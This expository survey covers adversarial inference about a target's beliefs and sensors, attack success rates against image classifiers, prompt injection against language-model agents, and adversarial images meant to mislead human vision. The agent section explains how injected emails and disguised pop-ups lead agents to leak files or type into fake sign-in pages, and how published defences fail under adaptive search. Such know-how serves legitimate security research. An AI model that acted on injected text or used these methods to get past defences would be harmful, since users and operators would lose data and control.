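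αₖ₊₁(π) ∝ *G*(*a* | π) Σ *B*(*y* | *x*) αₖ(π′),

where the sum runs over the target's possible previous beliefs, π′. *B*(*y* | *x*) is the probability, given the drone's true state, of the reading that would have moved the target from π′ to π. *G*(*a* | π) is the probability that a target with belief π would take the action he saw.

Suppose a radar estimates the probability that an aircraft is present. Its estimate starts at 50%, its readings are correct 80% of the time, and it switches on a tracking beam when the estimate exceeds 90%. An aircraft is present throughout. There is a 64% chance that the first two readings are both correct, in which case the estimate rises to 94% and the beam comes on. If the beam is still off after two readings, the attacker can infer that at least one was wrong. There is then an 89% chance that the readings disagreed and left the estimate at 50%, and an 11%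 chance that both were wrong and lowered it to 6%.

An attacker can use the target's later actions to work out what it believed earlier. If the beam comes on after the fourth reading, the target's belief after the second must have been 50% rather than 6%, because two more readings could have raised 6% only to 50%, which is too low to turn the beam on. Mattila, Lourenço and colleagues (2019), in *What Did Your Adversary Believe?*, derive a general method for revising past estimates this way. In 1,000 simulated runs of a system with three states and two actions, the method lowered the average error in the estimated beliefs. They assume that the attacker already knows how accurate the target's sensor is.

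### Estimating the accuracy of a sensor

The attacker can also use the target's actions to estimate that accuracy. Suppose he knows that the radar starts at 50% and acts above 90%, but not the accuracy of its readings, *q*. He plants false echoes, so he knows that every reading it receives says "aircraft". Each reading multiplies the radar's odds by *q*/(1 − *q*). The odds start at 1, and a belief of 90% corresponds to odds of 9, so the radar acts after *n* readings if

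(*q*/(1 − *q*))ⁿ > 9.

If the target acts after exactly two readings, then *q*/(1 − *q*) is greater than 3, so *q* is above 75%. One reading was not enough, so *q*/(1 − *q*) is at most 9, and *q* is at most 90%.

| Agreeing readings before the radar acts | Accuracy of each reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 90% |
| 2 | Above 75%, at most 90% |
| 3 | Above 67.5%, at most 75% |
| 4 | Above 63.4%, at most 67.5% |

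*q* is the accuracy that the radar's software assumes, which may differ from the sensor's real accuracy. Repeating the same test would not narrow the range for *q*, but a different test might. For example, if the radar acted after two readings when its belief started at 50%, the attacker can test it again when its belief starts at 25%. The radar will then act after two readings if *q* is above 83.9%, and after three if it is not. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy study the general problem of choosing the attacker's movements so that the target's responses give the most precise estimate of the target's sensor.

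The answer also depends on the threshold. If the radar really acts above 80%, then acting after two readings from a starting point of 50% implies an accuracy above 66.7% and at most 80%. From that single test, the attacker cannot distinguish a radar with a higher threshold and a good sensor from one with a lower threshold and a poorer sensor. This doesn't matter for some deceptions, since two false echoes will trigger the beam in either case. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, makes the similar point that many utility functions would lead a target to the same choices. He therefore estimates the set of functions that fit the observed actions and uses it to predict future ones.

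Actions are also noisy evidence. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy simulated a target that used a Kalman filter, and then they estimated its sensor's gain, which is how strongly the sensor responds to the state. They calculated that the smallest possible variance of an unbiased estimate was 22 to 73 times larger for an attacker who saw only noisy actions than for someone who saw the target's own readings. With a true gain of 3, the smallest possible typical error was about 0.58 from the actions and 0.07 from the readings. The disadvantage grew with the gain, probably because a target with a sensitive sensor already follows the true state so closely that more sensitivity hardly changes its actions.

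Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy assume that the target knows how the attacker's state changes. In practice it has to estimate this, and it may also be wrong about its own sensor. Mattila, Rojas and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems*, allow for both errors. Their method has four steps:

1. Work out the target's belief from each action.
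2. Find the values of *P* and *B* that explain how each belief turned into the next. These are the values that the target uses, whether or not they are right.
3. Work out which reading caused each change in belief.
4. Compare the readings with the true states, and count how often each reading occurred in each state. This gives the sensor's real accuracy.

A deceiver can use the target's own values of *P* and *B* to predict how it will interpret a reading, which is part of the inference rule. He can use the sensor's real accuracy to predict which readings his movements are likely to produce, which is part of the channel. With enough observations, his estimate of the sensor's accuracy can become better than the target's, unless the target recalibrates.

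In simulations of two small systems, with three and five states, about 50 successive beliefs were usually enough to recover *P* and *B*, compared with the 375 to 540 estimated from a rough formula. The algorithm received the exact beliefs, so the simulations did not test how well the method works when the attacker has to infer them from actions.

### What actions don't show

Some actions reveal exactly what a target believes. Suppose a gun crew thinks the enemy is at one of two points 100 metres apart, and aims to minimise the expected squared miss. If it aims 80 metres from the first point towards the second, it puts the probability of the second point at 80%. If the crew thinks the enemy could also be halfway between them, its aim can fit more than one belief. A crew that aims at the middle may be sure the enemy is there, or may think the enemy is equally likely to be at either end.

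Mattila and colleagues can recover a unique belief only if the attacker knows the target's costs and the target chooses freely from a continuous range of actions. They leave discrete actions, such as switching a beam on or off, to future work. If a target's actions do not depend on its beliefs, they reveal nothing about its sensor. Even in the radar example, once the belief is well above 90%, the beam stays on regardless of the next reading.

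The number of beliefs to consider can also become unmanageable. With *Y* possible readings, there can be *Y*ᵏ different beliefs after *k* steps. Three possible readings can lead to up to 59,049 beliefs after ten steps and about 3.5 billion after twenty. There are far fewer if the state never changes, because the order of the readings doesn't matter. Twenty readings of two kinds then lead to at most 21 beliefs. When the state can change, Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy suggest a particle filter, which follows a random sample of possible beliefs and gives more weight to those that fit the actions.

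They also assume that the target does not know anyone is probing it. A radar that suspected this could act to confuse the attacker, and in later work, Krishnamurthy considers how a sensor might hide its goals.

### Success rates by type of knowledge

Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled results on untargeted attacks against ImageNet classifiers from papers published in 2022 or later. These results give some idea of how much each kind of access helps an attacker.

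| What the attacker has | Attack success rate | Limit on the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates only | 19% to 93% (four attacks) | ℓ∞ for three, ℓ0 for one |
| Scores | 98.5% (one attack) | ℓ0 |
| Labels | 99.5% (one attack) | ℓ2 |
| Parameters | 96% to 100% (four attacks) | ℓ∞ for three, ℓ0 for one |
| Parameters, against hardened classifiers | 68.5% (one attack) | ℓ∞ |

The table does not isolate the effect of knowledge, because the attacks also differ in their methods, norms, budgets and targets. For example, the two query attacks make labels appear more useful than scores, even though an attacker with scores also has the labels. The 19% result comes from a single network, VGG-16, on which another attack that used only surrogates succeeded 87% of the time. The attackers with surrogates also typically had the target's training data and training procedure. Fenaux and Kerschbaum give two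 figures for one of the attacks that used parameters, 95.6% and 98.6%, so the low end of the range for those attacks is also uncertain.

Comparing attacks on a single network removes some of these differences. On ResNet-50, attacks that used surrogate models succeeded on 87% to 96% of pictures, compared with 98.0% for attacks that used the target's scores, 99.4% for those that used its labels and 97% to 99% for those that used its parameters. A well-informed attacker who can't query an ordinary classifier may therefore succeed nearly as often as one who can.

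The hardened classifiers got 39% of unaltered pictures wrong. If those pictures stayed wrong under attack, the attack with full knowledge succeeded on about 48% of the pictures that these classifiers would otherwise have labelled correctly. None of the surrogate attacks in the ImageNet comparison were tested on a hardened classifier. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate attack on hardened classifiers succeeded on 42.5% of pictures, averaged over five networks. (The survey prints 47.5%, which does not match its own figures for the five networks.) Two attacks that used the target's full parameters averaged about 42% on other hardened networks. The similar averages are weak evidence about the value of parameters, because the surrogate attack's success rate ranged from 22% to 52% depending on the network.

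A controlled comparison would change only what the attacker knows and keep the target, pictures, norm and budget the same. Suya and colleagues' test of labels against top scores comes closer to this, but its two attackers used different search methods. Demontis and colleagues' transfer experiments are better controlled because they used the same budget for attacks computed on the target and on surrogates.

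## Language-model agents and injected instructions

A language-model agent reads a single sequence that contains the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and whatever its tools return, such as web pages, emails and files. Only the operator and the user have the right to instruct it. The software usually marks where each part begins, but the model still has to infer who wrote a passage and whether to act on it. Prompt injection is an attempt to make the model get that inference wrong.

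Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her email, and one message comes from an attacker who wants a private file. The agent may be deceived about who is speaking, and send the file because it thinks the message is an instruction from its operator. Or it may recognise that the message comes from a stranger but be deceived about what the user wants, and conclude that the summary requires sending the file. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of deception among the attacks that worked.

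Most injections work through the meaning of their words, although an attacker can hide those words from human readers, for example by image scaling. Gradients are unreliable for choosing the wording, because a small change can alter the model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. A copy of the target's parameters therefore probably helps less here than against an image classifier, and attackers rely more on trial and error.

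### What the attacker can know

An attacker may know some or all of the following:

- The model. He can practise on it if the developer sells access or publishes the parameters.
- The system prompt. It shows him what genuine instructions from the operator look like.
- The tools. They determine which harmful actions the agent can take.
- The user's task. It tells him which requests would seem relevant, but he often has to guess it, because he plants his text before the user arrives.
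- The defence. He may know what it inspects and what makes it raise an alarm.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model: white-box, black-box with scores for possible outputs, and black-box with only the final text. None of these levels specifies what the attacker knows about the defence.

The word "adaptive" causes further confusion. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), machine-learning researchers use it for attackers who know the defence, and security researchers use it for attackers who refine their attempts by interacting with the target. The paper calls the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". Many experiments give the attacker both advantages.

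### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Some add special wording to the prompt, and others retrain the model, screen its inputs with a separate detector or rely on a secret check. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose attack methods to suit each defence. One was an automated search in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, much as detectors for image classifiers had failed years earlier.

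They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate of a fixed, published attack, followed by that of a search with up to 800 queries. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 5% / 96% |
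| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 1% / 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 4% / 99% |
| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 4% / 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 0% / 64% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 84% |

Spotlighting marks off trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks on these two prompting defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure matches the result for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that was already hard to fool with the fixed attack. The 95% figure does not hold for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded 47% of the time.

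Nasr and colleagues warn that their results may not be comparable across defences. They mostly followed the test in each defence's original paper, so a successful attack might mean a harmful answer in one case and an unauthorised action in another. They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Such defences suit only a limited set of tasks.

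More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was in place. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one did better than the search, with 75%, and two did worse.

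Individual submissions rarely worked. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% succeeded with no defence and 0.4% with MELON. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% succeeded with no defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard probably did not make the agent easier to fool, so the difference may reflect who took part and how hard they tried.

### Knowledge of the defence or greater effort

There are at least two possible reasons why the search succeeded more often than the fixed attack. It made many more attempts, and it was sometimes designed with the defence in mind. The results for agents with no added defence give some idea of the effect of the extra attempts, since there was no such defence to design around. Among these agents, success rose from 30% with the fixed attack to 100% with the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0% to 75% on GPT-5 Mini.

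The only direct test of how much the attacker's knowledge matters comes from attacks on MELON, a defense that runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON flags them as coming from the untrusted material. On the model Llama 3.3, a fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time, a search for attacks without knowledge of MELON 76%, and a search with full knowledge of it 95%. Searching therefore added 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the defense added another 19.

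That result covers one defence on one model, and even the uninformed search received feedback from the defended agent, so it could adapt to MELON without a description of it. The study's other results cannot separate the two causes. The study was designed to test whether the defences would withstand a strong attacker, which doesn't require knowing why they fail.

Other experiments vary the attacker's effort more directly. In *AutoDojo* (2026), two automated attackers did better against nearly every defence when they received larger training budgets. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks on the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% of the time at the full budget.

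A short test can miss defences that fail only after many attempts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) studied direct injection, in which the attacker is the user and tries to extract confidential information. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed. With a filter on the model's output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

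Knowing how a defence works may help an attacker less when the defence does not depend on how the model interprets its input. Progent restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an attack designed against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. According to the paper, this result may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

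### Success over repeated attempts

Some developers now publish success rates for more than one attempt. The figures below are for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. They come from different tests, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
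| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6. The last two rows come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

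If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured success rate was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder than others. An attacker may need only a few attempts in an easy scenario and make no progress in a hard one.

Results also depend on where the agent works. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios that used Anthropic's own software. These are Anthropic's own tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

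### Pop-ups that look ordinary

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers with different knowledge of the defence. The agents worked on copies of ten websites where a pop-up, such as a sign-in notice, led to an action that benefited the attacker. An attack succeeded if the agent typed into a fake sign-in page, granted a permission or requested a file before the defence intervened. One kind of agent received only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

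All the attackers knew the website and the user's task. The uninformed attacker used a fixed set of pages. The informed attacker had a description of the defence, but not its parameters, and could revise each page over up to ten rounds of feedback. In each cell below, the first figure is for the fixed pages and the second is for the revised ones.

| Defence | Agent with page elements | Screenshot-only agent |
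|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% / not tested | 92.0% / not tested |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% / 80.6% | 24.3% / 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% / 74.1% | 60.9% / 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% / 95.2% | 36.9% / 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% / 92.0% | 91.5% / 96.1% |
| Average of all defences tested | 81.4% / 92.0% | 78.2% / 91.9% |

Most defences hardly slowed the uninformed attacker, so the high averages for informed attackers are a poor measure of how much their information helped. The large gains came against the few defences that had stopped the uninformed attacker. SnapGuard lost much of its protection, possibly because nearly all its alarms came from a single check of the screenshot's visual complexity. As in the study by Nasr and colleagues, the informed attacker also made more attempts, so the gains reflect both better information and more attempts.

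The uninformed attacker had a good general idea of what detectors look for. The attacker's pop-ups contained ordinary-looking requests, and the addresses behind their buttons did not appear in the screenshots. On an older set of download pop-ups that stated the malicious request openly, WARD-2B reduced the attack success rate against the screenshot-only agent from 82.7% to 0%. On the ordinary-looking pages, the rate was 91.5%, and adapting them to WARD-2B added only 4.6 percentage points. The two sets of pages differ in other ways, but knowing roughly how detectors work appears to have helped the attacker much more than knowing the details of WARD-2B.

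A third attacker took pages that had already worked against Qwen3-VL-8B and used them against two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, without querying either model first. With the same defences in place, the pages succeeded 84% to 95% of the time, on average. On Qwen itself, they succeeded 97% to 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues selected only successful pages, so these rates overstate what an attacker could expect from an arbitrary page. Still, the results suggest that a message whose meaning misleads one model will often mislead another, even when the attacker does not know which model is the target.

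Retraining WARD-2B on the attack pages reduced the success rate of the fixed pages to 0%. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups shown to the screenshot-only agent and 77% of those shown to the other agent.

### Filters between the tools and the agent

Some defences filter what a tool returns before the agent reads it. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two such filters that use language models. PromptArmor deletes any injected text it finds, while their own filter, the Sanitizer, rewrites the whole output without the suspicious parts. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, the Sanitizer reduced the attacks' success rate from 58% to 0%.

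They then tried stronger attacks on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed.

| Stage | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed messages that disguise the injection as trustworthy information | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Up to ten revisions, with feedback and knowledge of the defence | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

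Most of PromptArmor's failures were against messages that were not revised in response to it, although the researchers who wrote them knew how such filters work. The figure for the last stage of the attack is small partly because only 28% of the cases were left to attack. The attacker succeeded in about one in eight of those, compared with one in five of the cases left against the Sanitizer. The last stage again increases both the attacker's knowledge and its effort.

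Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that some benchmarks count successes that have little to do with deception. Agent Security Bench, for example, added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection at every step and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate of attacks on an undefended agent fell from 74% to 9%.

### Defaults and recommendations

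An attacker may be able to steer an agent without giving it any instructions. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) studied how agents respond to the way options are presented. They had fourteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, play a game previously tested on people, and compared the models with the human players. In the game, the player chooses among baskets of prizes with hidden values and pays to reveal the values one at a time.

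People chose the default basket 88% of the time when the game offered it as a default, and chose the same basket 51% of the time when there was no default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two other models accepted the default every time. Accepting it was not necessarily a mistake, since it was usually a fairly good basket. Random recommendations are a better test of whether a model follows a cue regardless of its value. People accepted 35% of these recommendations when they came before their first choice and 25% when they came afterwards, and many models accepted considerably more.

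An attacker could not assume that all models respond this way. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 64% of early recommendations but only 13% of late ones, so its response was stronger than people's in one case and weaker in the other. At their standard settings, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in their responses to defaults, recommendations or highlighted information. But extra reasoning was expensive in the game with defaults, where GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much with low reasoning effort as with minimal effort, and over 100 times as much with medium effort.

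The game is simpler than most real tasks, and Cherep and colleagues do not claim that the effects will be equally large elsewhere. They also studied particular models' past choices to design helpful nudges for those models, in one case training a surrogate to imitate them. For the stronger reasoning models, they found it hard to improve on nudges derived from a model of human decision-making.

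## Misleading human vision with models of it

An attacker who wants to mislead a person's vision has to compute the image on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the person, because a person has no parameters to copy and answers too slowly for attacks that need thousands of queries.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a change that fools many networks might also fool people. They computed targeted changes on ten image classifiers at once. To imitate the eye, which sees sharply only near the centre of gaze, they added a "retinal layer" that blurs a picture more and more towards its edges before it reaches the networks. This stops the attack from relying on detail that the viewer could not see.

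Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 70 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that interrupt visual processing, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The attack could change each pixel value by 32 steps out of 255, which is noticeable but generally leaves the original label obvious to anyone with time to look. As a control, the researchers flipped the computed change upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped change has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. It had almost no effect on two networks kept for testing. Of the 35 participants who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the real attack than with the flipped one.

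In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's label more than half the time in all three groups of classes, so the changes influenced which mistakes people made as well as how many. The study did not measure how much the retinal layer contributed, but when the researchers removed it for one picture of a cat, they thought the altered cat looked less like a dog.

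### Small effects without a time limit

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a brief-viewing experiment in which the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. Both the total of 38 participants and the number in each condition match the 2018 study, so the result appears to come from a new analysis of the same data, not a replication.

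Their three other experiments, with about 390 participants each, had no time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 steps. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In the first experiment, the photograph showed a cat, and the attack had made one version more cat-like and the other less. In the second, the photograph showed something else, and one version had been altered towards "cat" while the other had a mirror image of the same change. In the third, the attack had altered the two versions towards different classes, and the question alternated between those classes.

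People chose the version the attacker intended 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The third experiment rules out a general preference for one of the pictures, because people answered differently about the same pair when the question changed. But the question was odd, since people had to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. When they had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps. The attack therefore influenced a choice that the picture's obvious content could not settle, but seldom changed what people thought the picture showed.

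The changes affected networks far more than people. With changes of 2 steps, people made the choice the attacker intended on 52% of trials in the third experiment, while a network that the researchers had not used to compute the changes did so on 85.3%. Over 1,000 choices, the attacker would gain about 20 more than chance from people and 353 more from the network.

### A better surrogate at the same budget

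These weak effects might mean that human vision resists small changes, or that ordinary networks are poor models of it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, distinguished between these explanations by changing only the surrogate model. They used four versions of ResNet50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10. With each version, they used the PGD attack to alter the same photographs within the same limits.

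The main comparison limited changes to a Euclidean size of 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture, shifts each value by about 20 steps out of 255. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart by the same measure. Random noise of size 30 hardly affects what people report.

The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each trial went as follows:

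1. A picture appeared at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern before or after it.
2. The screen went blank for another 200 milliseconds.
3. Nine buttons appeared in random positions, labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.
4. The participant chose the best description, with no time limit.

Changes computed on the ordinary network barely affected people at this budget. With changes computed on the network hardened at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attacker aimed for a specific category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending the photograph with a real one from that category, within the same budget, had no effect.

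The experiment is close to the controlled comparison that research on image classifiers lacks. None of the surrogates had learned from people's answers. Hardening made the network a better model of human vision as a by-product, but more hardening did not always help. Compared with the version hardened at 3, the version hardened at 1 was much less effective, and the one hardened at 10 disrupted people's answers somewhat less for a given budget.

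Even the best surrogate overestimated the effect on people. Disrupting people at the same rate as a second hardened network, trained from a different random seed, took about twice as large a change. The result did not require a brief glimpse, as it changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. It also did not depend on the source of the photographs. Targeted success was 55% with pictures collected from the internet and social media, and 70% when the attack started from random noise.

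Gaziv and colleagues do not describe using a retinal layer. Their pictures covered about 6 degrees of the visual field, compared with 14 in the 2018 experiment, so most of each picture fell where the eye sees sharply. That may be why they didn't need one. An attacker whose picture appears at the edge of someone's view might still need such a layer.

### Surrogates fitted to brain cells

An attacker could also improve a surrogate by fitting it to recordings from a brain. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) recorded how 22 face-selective neurons in a macaque responded to about 1,000 pictures, and trained a model to predict those responses from a network's internal features. They then altered photographs of human faces until the model predicted the responses that monkey faces produce, and asked people whether each face was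 human or monkey.

At the largest change tested, about 28 steps per pixel value, people called 64% of the altered human faces monkeys. They had at least a second to look at each one. Changes computed on 14 ordinary networks were generally ineffective, and blending each face with the most similar monkey face worked less well than changes computed on the neural model. The comparison between the neural model and the 14 networks is less controlled than the one between hardened and ordinary networks, because the attack on the neural model was designed to match a pattern of responses, while the other attack was meant to produce a label.

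A good surrogate also gave no advantage in some cases. Blending worked best for making a monkey's face look human (77% success) and for making a noise pattern look like a face (94%). It worked well on noise because a meaningless background has nothing to compete with a faint face. The neural model did worse on the cells it was meant to imitate than on people. Only about 19% of the altered human faces produced monkey-like responses in the recorded neurons. The model had learned from unaltered pictures and predicted responses to altered ones poorly.

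Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) later controlled neurons more precisely in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They recorded from about ten sites in a macaque's visual cortex, fitted a model overnight and tested new pictures the next day. Barely visible changes to the pictures raised the activity of chosen sites while mostly leaving the others alone. One site that normally fired 54 to 294 times a second averaged 514. The model correctly ranked which patterns of activity would be easiest to produce, but overestimated how strongly the neurons would respond.

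The same model predicted that no single change would work on every picture, so the attack has to fit the picture the animal is looking at. The researchers also tested rapid sequences of cropped pictures that imitate eye movements, and still produced a recognisable version of the pattern they wanted. They measured only neural activity, so the monkeys may not have seen anything different.

### Pictures and answer options

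In psychology, the debate over whether people and networks see alike began with abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, such as a golden blob labeled a bagel. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people these patterns and asked them to guess the network's label. Participants were right 74% of the time when the alternative was a random label from the same set. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.

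Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the 88% is the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, however slightly. By the same method, about 45% of participants would count as agreeing with the network even if they were blindfolded. The average participant matched about 10% of the network's labels, compared with 2% by chance.

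They then showed that agreement depends on the choice of pictures and answers. When people chose between the network's label and three random alternatives, they agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the alternatives shared a visible feature with the picture, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a pattern with a glowing orange curve that the network calls a volcano. Using the least convincing pattern for each category pushed agreement below chance, even with random alternatives. Patterns that fooled at least nine out of ten networks did no better against similar-looking alternatives.

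This objection only partly applies to the altered photographs. When Elsayed and colleagues made people choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane, a slight resemblance could decide their answer, just as it could for the orange curve. Veerabadran and colleagues also named the attacker's category in the question for their untimed comparisons. Their controls show that the changes caused the bias, but neither experiment shows that anyone would have thought of a dog or a cat unprompted. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the 2018 effect is real but stress that it is small, since people's accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points while networks misclassified the same pictures with high confidence.

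The 2023 experiment with hardened networks is harder to dismiss. The correct answer was always among the nine options, the starting photographs were a random sample, and the attack aimed at every other category in turn. People chose from the same options whether the images came from ordinary or hardened surrogates, so the options can't explain why one kind failed and the other succeeded. They may still have inflated the 60%. A shape with a shell and claws had only one plausible label on the list, and adding "lobster" and "scorpion" would have made the test stricter.

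### Where hardened networks and people disagree

Other studies support using hardened networks as surrogates for human vision. *L-WISE* (2024) reports that such a network's score for the correct category strongly predicts how often people will misjudge a photograph, and that raising the score makes the photograph easier to recognise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested people and networks on computer-generated images. People's accuracy correlated closely with that of every hardened network, but with that of only some ordinary networks.

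Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for pictures on which the resemblance fails. They took four strongly hardened classifiers, two at a time, and used an image generator to search for pictures that the two would confidently label differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 pictures. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

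The four classifiers' agreement with participants had to average about 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair could agree with any given answer. The experiment showed that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest, and that people found the pictures much less ambiguous than the classifiers' disagreement would suggest. A fairer estimate of how often hardened classifiers agree with people comes from 17 others that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

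The search looked for difficult cases, so these rates don't predict how often an ordinary attack would fail. The classifiers were also trained against changes limited by the ℓ∞ norm, and Gaziv and colleagues found that surrogates hardened this way were significantly worse at steering people than those hardened with a Euclidean limit. Still, an attacker can't treat a hardened surrogate's confidence as proof that a person will agree. He could discard pictures on which several surrogates disagree, but this wouldn't catch mistakes they all share.

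### Deceiving the viewer or changing the picture

If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a crab to most people, they are not obviously mistaken. In the brief-viewing experiment, Elsayed and colleagues could say that people who had only a glimpse were wrong, because people with unlimited time still saw the original animal. They warned that anyone trying to fool people without a time limit would need a standard of truth other than human labels. The effect of the hardened surrogates lasted through the longest viewing time tested, 800 milliseconds, so a longer look within that range doesn't provide such a standard.

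The same problem affects tests of machines. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a picture of a house that was changed by at most 8 steps per pixel value, after which both a classifier and people overwhelmingly labelled it a road. Standard benchmarks would count this as a successful attack, because they assume that such a small change can't alter what a picture shows.

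A viewer who believes that the altered picture looks like a crab may well be right. She is deceived if she takes it for an untouched photograph and concludes that a crab was in front of the camera, even if the picture now clearly shows one. An ordinary forgery deceives in the same way, and a forger who pastes in a crab can judge the result by eye, without a separate model of human vision. The surrogate lets the attacker get the same answer from the viewer with a smaller change to the picture, which helps him mainly if it makes the tampering harder to notice.

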